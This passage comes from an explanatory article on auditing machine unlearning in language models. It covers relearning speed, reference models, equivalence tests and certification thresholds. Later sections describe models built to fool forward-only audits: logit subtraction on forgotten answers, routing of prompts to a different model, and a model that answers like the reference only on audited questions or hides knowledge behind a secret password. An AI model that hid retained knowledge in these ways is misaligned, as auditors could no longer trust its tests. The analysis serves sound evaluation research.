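| Random weights | 50.0% | more than 1,000 |
| One scrubbed model, original scale | – | 280 |
| The same model, $\alpha = 32$ | – | 25 |

Rescaling the scrubbed model changed how quickly it relearned the task, but not its outputs or the information in its representations. At the original scale, it relearned more slowly than a model never trained on the task, so an auditor might have concluded that nothing useful was left. After rescaling, it relearned three times faster than the untrained model, which looks like strong evidence of retained knowledge.

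Measuring usable information wouldn't have predicted these times either. With a linear probe at the last layer, the scrubbed model had 0.115 nats of usable information about which of the two topics an article was about, slightly less than the 0.140 nats for a network with random weights. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) But the scrubbed model recovered in a few hundred updates, while the random network didn't recover within 1,000.

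The comparison between 252 and 75 has weaknesses. The model never trained on the task classified only 34% of the kept topics correctly, compared with 96% for the scrubbed model, so the two differed in much more than their knowledge of the forgotten topics. The researchers also didn't rescale the untrained model, and doing so might lower its figure of 75 too.

The drop from 280 to 25 is more convincing because both figures come from the same model, with the same training batches and the same choice of three learning rates. But it comes from a single run, and the highest of the three rates worked best at both scales, so higher rates might have shortened both times, perhaps by different amounts. The effect can also be much smaller. When Rosati and colleagues rescaled Pythia-14M by six factors between 1/4 and 8, the model took between 865 and 1,825 steps to memorise 128 random associations.

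A model's recovery time under one attack is weak evidence of whether a capability was removed or only suppressed, unless the auditor has attacked a reference model just as hard. A model may relearn a removed capability quickly because the training data supplies everything that was missing, and a suppressed capability may also be slow to recover.

### Where the recovered information comes from

A model with no information about the correct answers can still produce them after one training step because the attacker's examples supply that information. In the $aX$ example, if the correct label were $-X$, the developer would release the same model. Training would move the weight to $-1$ instead of $+1$ only because the attacker's examples would have different labels.

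Like training on the WHO's founding date, this is not a garbling of the weights, so the rule doesn't limit it. The rule does limit fine-tuning on independent data, so if an answer comes back after such fine-tuning, the model must have kept some information about it, however many steps the fine-tuning took.

Rescaling is a garbling that an attacker can reverse. Either version of the model can therefore be converted exactly into the other, and the Le Cam deficiency is zero in both directions. Since an attacker can rescale the weights before starting, the best attack on one version can do as well as the best attack on the other, as Blackwell's theorem implies. The figures of 280 and 25 updates describe how one fixed attack performs on two equivalent models. An attacker who knows about rescaling needs at most 25 updates, plus one pass over the weights, to restore the capability in the scrubbed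 model.

This argument does not undermine certified removal, which requires the unlearned model's weights to match the reference model's in distribution. Rescaling one of the models would break the match, because a tester could tell them apart by the sizes of their query and key matrices. But even a perfect match guarantees only that the unlearned model will relearn as slowly as the reference model, which needs just one step in the $aX$ example.

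To promise more than that, someone would have to prove an upper limit on how much progress any permitted attack can make at every stage of training. Rosati and colleagues instead prove that, under certain conditions, each step of gradient descent removes at least a fixed share of the remaining error. If that share is 10%, 44 steps are enough to remove 99% of the error. A developer can use this lower bound to predict that a model will relearn quickly, but not to certify that another model will relearn slowly. Measuring the slopes at release isn't enough to certify slow relearning either, because the slopes change as soon as training begins.

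## What should the unlearned model be compared with?

Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to an answer before unlearning it and 20% afterwards. The drop from the original model is large, but 20% fails a fixed rule that the probability must be below 5%. It also looks like a leak compared with the 1% assigned by the base model, the version from before the material was learned. But the reference model, trained only on the retained material, might also assign 20%, because it can partly work out the answer from that material. In that case, 20% is what the formal definition of unlearning requires.

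Researchers use all four comparisons. Running the reference model through a certificate's own tests is a good way to check that the pass marks make sense. If a model that never learned the material fails, the marks measure something other than removal.

### What retraining leaves behind

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) gives an example from TOFU. In the forget set, an invented author, Elvin Mammadov, draws inspiration from the rich culture, history and bustling life of Baku. A model that had never seen this answer wrote that his books reflect the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere. A rule against revealing any part of the forgotten answer would fail this model. The paper proposes blocking such replies anyway, which may be sensible for a chatbot but is a different goal from removal.

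*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "deletion floor" for the error on a deleted item of a model retrained without that item. In its simulations, this error was about eight times lower when one close relative of the deleted item stayed in the data than when none did.

High error marks can therefore conflict with certified removal. Suppose error runs from 0 to 1 and the reference's expected error on a deleted item is 0.1. If a rule demands at least 0.5, Polat and colleagues show that certified removal with $\delta = 0$ is possible only if

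$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 1.6.$$

The developer would have to make the unlearned model noticeably different from a retrained one just to pass.

The right reference also depends on the goal. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates removing the influence of listed examples from removing the whole behaviour those examples represent. A model retrained without a person's medical record is the right reference for removing that record. Removing dangerous virology knowledge requires a reference model that never saw any of the dangerous material, including examples missing from the forget set.

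### Two retrained models also differ

Training is random, so there is no single reference model to match. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained three models on the same retained TOFU authors with different random seeds. They asked each model for the profession of a forgotten author's father and scored various answers by the negative natural logarithm of their probability, in nats, so less likely answers score higher. The answer "a professional videographer" scored 1.2 nats in one model and 6.4 in another, which means the first model gave it about 180 times the probability.

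The three models still favoured similar guesses. None scored above 10.6 nats on any of the ten answers that the first model ranked most likely, while every unlearned model scored at least 13.8 on all ten. When Cho and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers, none of the five unlearning methods produced a model as close to a reference as the references were to each other.

A very sensitive test can fail even a properly retrained model. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) trained an image classifier and chose ten random images to forget. They compared the reference model with models retrained on the same data, but with a different batch size or half as many steps. Three of their four statistical tests detected a difference every time.

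They propose asking instead whether the unlearned model is closer to the reference than to the original. Both retrained models passed this test, as did one of four simple unlearning methods. The test avoids penalising harmless differences, but it's a weak test for certification because a model that had moved only slightly more than halfway towards the reference could pass.

The effect of unlearning also depends on the order of the training data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the same four datasets in different orders, then used the same procedure to unlearn one dataset. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of that dataset's replies by 14.9 if the dataset had come first in training and by 2.9 if it had come last.

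Yu and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that gradient ascent makes such differences grow exponentially. If the gap between two models grows by 10% per step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps, so the two can't both end up near the same reference. They conclude that no method that uses only the forget set and ignores the training history can match retraining in general. This doesn't cover methods that also use retained data. An auditor can still train the reference in the original order, which at least makes the target clearer.

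Randomness also affects claims about unlearning methods. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, point out that researchers often run a method several times on one trained model. If they train $I$ models and unlearn each one $J$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right).$$

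For one image-unlearning method, accuracy on forgotten images had a variance of about 39 between trained models and about 23 between unlearning runs on the same model. Averaging ten unlearning runs on one trained model would therefore give a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, while averaging one run on each of ten trained models would reduce it to 2.5. Evaluators need this average to recommend a method, but not to certify a single released model.

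### A certificate that its own reference fails

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested how much the choice of comparison matters. They used nine open models from five families, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and ran each with five random seeds, giving 45 combinations that they call cells. In each cell, they taught the model four invented facts to forget and four to keep, mixed with ordinary text. They trained the reference model on the same data without the four facts to forget.

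They then produced 820 unlearned candidates. Some came from gradient ascent and NPO, and others from methods that try to restore the model's earlier behaviour, for example by subtracting the weight changes that the forgotten facts had caused. Their certificate had three parts:

- A screen compared the forgotten facts with control facts that no model had ever learned, using phrasings held out from training and unlearning.
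- The model's surprise at the retained facts had to be at most 0.5 nats.
- After retraining on the forgotten facts, the candidate's outputs on retained facts and ordinary text had to be within 0.5 nats of the original model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The reference passed the screen in 43 of the 45 cells, but it passed the retained-facts test in only 11, the retraining test in 7, and the whole certificate in 1.

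The fixed thresholds were the problem. The original model had learned the retained facts, yet it met the 0.5-nat limit for them in only 4 cells, with a median score of 1.20. It also failed the retraining test in 31 cells because the extra training changed its outputs. Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed all three parts, but this is weak evidence against the unlearning methods because even the reference could hardly pass.

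To measure retraining noise, Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference three times in one cell per family and compared the scores on each forgotten fact. The 90th percentile of the differences ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across the five families, with a median of 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. Three rebuilds are too few to estimate the noise well.

Comparing with a reference doesn't help much if the auditor asks the wrong questions. Yang and Yeung first selected candidates that matched the reference on the phrasings used in training. On held-out phrasings, these candidates gave the forgotten facts a higher log-probability than facts they had never learned, by an average of 2.82 nats. This gap is a factor of about 17 in probability and about three times the median retraining noise, so the candidates had evidently kept some of the knowledge.

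Translation can have a similar effect. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a model that unlearned facts in English. It then passed the TOFU criterion in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed it on the same facts in native Hindi script.

Testing only with paraphrases can also miss what the original wording would reveal. Cho and colleagues found that a model's forgetting score on paraphrased answers improved greatly after gradient ascent, but the model still recited some of the original answers word for word. An auditor should therefore test both the original wording and new phrasings.

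### How many facts a test needs

The screen ranks facts by the candidate's surprisal minus the base model's. If the candidate kept the facts it was meant to forget, its surprisal on them should be lower than the base model's, and those facts should rank below the control facts.

With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ control facts, there are $\binom{m+n}{m}$ ways to choose which places in the ranking the forgotten facts occupy. If the two kinds of fact are really alike, all of these are equally likely. The strongest possible evidence of retention is that every forgotten fact ranks below every control fact, which happens by chance with probability

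$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}.$$

An auditor who tests many candidates also has to allow for false alarms. Holm's method, which Yang and Yeung use, limits the chance of even one false alarm among $K$ candidates to $\alpha$. It rejects nothing unless the smallest $p$-value is at most $\alpha/K$. The test can therefore reject a candidate only if

$$\binom{m+n}{m} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

With 20 candidates and $\alpha = 0.05$, the auditor needs at least 400 arrangements.

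| Forgotten facts | Control facts | Arrangements | Smallest possible $p$-value | Can the test reject anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 1.4% | No |
| 4 | 8 | 495 | 0.20% | Yes |
| 4 | 16 | 4,845 | 0.02% | Yes |

With four control facts, every candidate passes the screen, even one that retains everything. With 16, the screen rejected 498 of the 820 candidates. Adding control facts takes little work because the auditor only has to run the models on them, whereas adding forgotten facts would change what the model learned.

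Meeting this condition only makes rejection possible. With four forgotten facts, the test could still easily miss a small amount of retained knowledge.

### Failing to find a difference

The other 322 candidates passed the screen, but passing didn't show that they matched a model that had never learned the facts. The median gap between their scores on forgotten and control facts was 1.93 nats, about twice the median retraining noise. Only 28% were statistically equivalent to the never-learned state within 0.93 nats.

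A standard significance test assumes there is no difference unless the evidence against that is strong enough, so a small or noisy test will often fail to detect one. An equivalence test assumes the difference is too large to accept unless the developer supplies evidence that it is smaller.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses a common version called two one-sided tests. The researcher chooses an acceptable margin in advance, then tests separately whether the difference is above the lower limit and below the upper one. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that a 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin. The intervals below are invented and use a margin of 0.93 nats.

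| 90% interval for the difference | Difference detected? | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.8 | No | Yes |
| −1.0 to 1.6 | No | No |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2 to 2.0 | Yes | No |

The second model would pass an ordinary test only because the measurement was too imprecise, and the third would fail it even though its difference is small enough to accept.

The main measure of forgetting in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) has this weakness. It compares how strongly the unlearned model and the reference prefer wrong answers to right ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. *TOFU* treats a high $p$-value as a sign of strong forgetting.

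*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) explains that this measures how easily the test can detect a difference, not how large the difference is. Suppose the largest gap is 0.2. With the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set, the $p$-value is about 0.4, so the model passes. With the 200 questions in the next larger set, the same gap gives a $p$-value below 0.001, so the model fails. A developer could therefore score better by asking fewer questions.

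*Unlearning in LLMs* continues the practice by treating any $p$-value above 0.1 as strong forgetting, and describes methods that exceed this threshold as achieving "statistically significant forgetting". A high $p$-value means the test found no significant difference, which isn't significant evidence of forgetting.

Retraining noise is a natural starting point for setting an equivalence test's margin. Yang and Yeung used it to build a second certificate, which compared each candidate with the measured performance of the reference and original models in its cell. Thirty-eight candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 cells. But 29 of them came from the Qwen family, which had the noisiest retraining and therefore the widest margin, at 2.92 nats. When the researchers applied the narrowest margin, 0.82 nats, to every family, only four candidates passed. Unreliable training shouldn't make removal easier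 to certify, so an auditor should also cap the margin based on how much retained knowledge would be harmful.

### Lowering the answer's score

Yang and Yeung also tested models they had built to hide knowledge. For the simplest, they took the original model, which still contained all the facts, and subtracted 10 from the logits of the tokens in the answers to be forgotten. They then applied all their forward-only tests, in which they ran the model and read its outputs without inspecting or changing its weights.

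The screen alone passed this model in 28 of 45 cells, because it rejects only models that appear to have too much knowledge. The equivalence test caught many of these cases because the model appeared to have too little. But in 12 cells, subtracting 10 happened to bring the answers' scores close to the reference's, and the model passed every forward-only test with its knowledge intact. A developer who adjusted the amount subtracted for each model could probably pass more often. Yang and Yeung say that catching this trick requires a relearning test or access to the weights.

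A more elaborate model sent any prompt that named the subject of a forgotten fact to the base model and all other prompts to the original model. The screen rejected it in 35 cells because the base model answered questions about the forgotten facts, while the slightly different original model answered the control questions. Sending the control questions to the base model as well would presumably remove this difference.

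These examples illustrate a general limit, for which Yang and Yeung sketch an argument. Suppose an auditor asks a finite list of questions $Q$ and looks only at the outputs. Now imagine a model $c$ that behaves like this:

$$c(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the reference's output} & \text{if } x \in Q, \\ \text{the original model's output} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$c$ gives the auditor the same answers as the reference, so it passes any test the reference passes. But outside the list, it can still do everything the original could. A longer list only changes which such model would pass. Choosing each question by a fixed rule based on earlier answers doesn't help either, because $c$ gives the same answers as the reference and so faces the same questions.

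The argument rules out a certificate that covers every possible model. Certificates may still be possible for a restricted class, such as models that were made with a known unlearning method and not designed to fool the test. Random questions can also help, because a developer can't prepare for questions they can't predict. But even a long list of random questions would almost certainly miss a leak that only a secret password triggers.

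The argument also doesn't cover auditors with access to the weights. In these examples, such an auditor could find the subtraction or the second model. But weights can contain information in forms that nobody recognises, and nobody can yet prove that an unlearned large language model is formally indistinguishable from a retrained one.

### When an auditor can do without a reference

Control facts, which are facts of the same kind as the forgotten one that the model never learned, can sometimes replace a retrained model as the comparison. If the forgotten fact is arbitrary and nothing in the retained data hints at it, a model that never learned it should assign it about the same probability as a control fact. The auditor can then use the control facts to set the pass mark.

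This fails when the retained data imply the forgotten fact. Consider two cases in which the auditor gets the same scores for every candidate and every control fact. In the first, the forgotten fact is arbitrary, and the reference's surprisal on it would be 8 nats. In the second, the reference could infer the fact from the retained data, and its surprisal would be only 1 nat. A candidate that scores 1 nat has kept the fact in the first case but may match the reference perfectly in the second. Without the reference, the auditor can't tell the two cases apart, so any rule based on these scores alone must give the wrong verdict in one of them.

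Yang and Yeung prove that, under strong assumptions, a method that never uses the reference can always choose an adequate candidate if and only if the reference's level of forgetting can be calculated from what the auditor observes. Statisticians call such a level identifiable.

TOFU doesn't meet this condition. Its invented biographies follow patterns that a model can learn from the retained authors. The reference's surprisal on the forgotten answers was only about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 on the control questions. Yang and Yeung's screen therefore rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs, and a perfectly retrained model would presumably have failed too. They recommend a verdict of "uncertified" in such cases.

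They also suggest a way to find out in advance whether a fact is inferable. The auditor gives the base model the supporting evidence in the prompt, measures its surprise at the fact, and subtracts the original model's surprise:

$$\widehat{G} = \text{surprise}_{\text{base}}(\text{fact} \mid \text{evidence}) - \text{surprise}_{\text{original}}(\text{fact}).$$

If $\widehat{G}$ is large, the evidence doesn't reveal the fact, and control facts may be a good substitute for the reference. If $\widehat{G}$ is near zero, the retained data probably reveal the fact.

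In controlled tests, $\widehat{G}$ had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the reference and the original model. Its average error was 1.7 nats, larger than the median retraining noise, so it is better for sorting facts into the two groups than for setting a precise pass mark. The auditor also must know which retained texts support the fact. This is easy when researchers wrote those texts themselves, but much harder for a virology fact that a model could piece together from thousands of ordinary biology papers.
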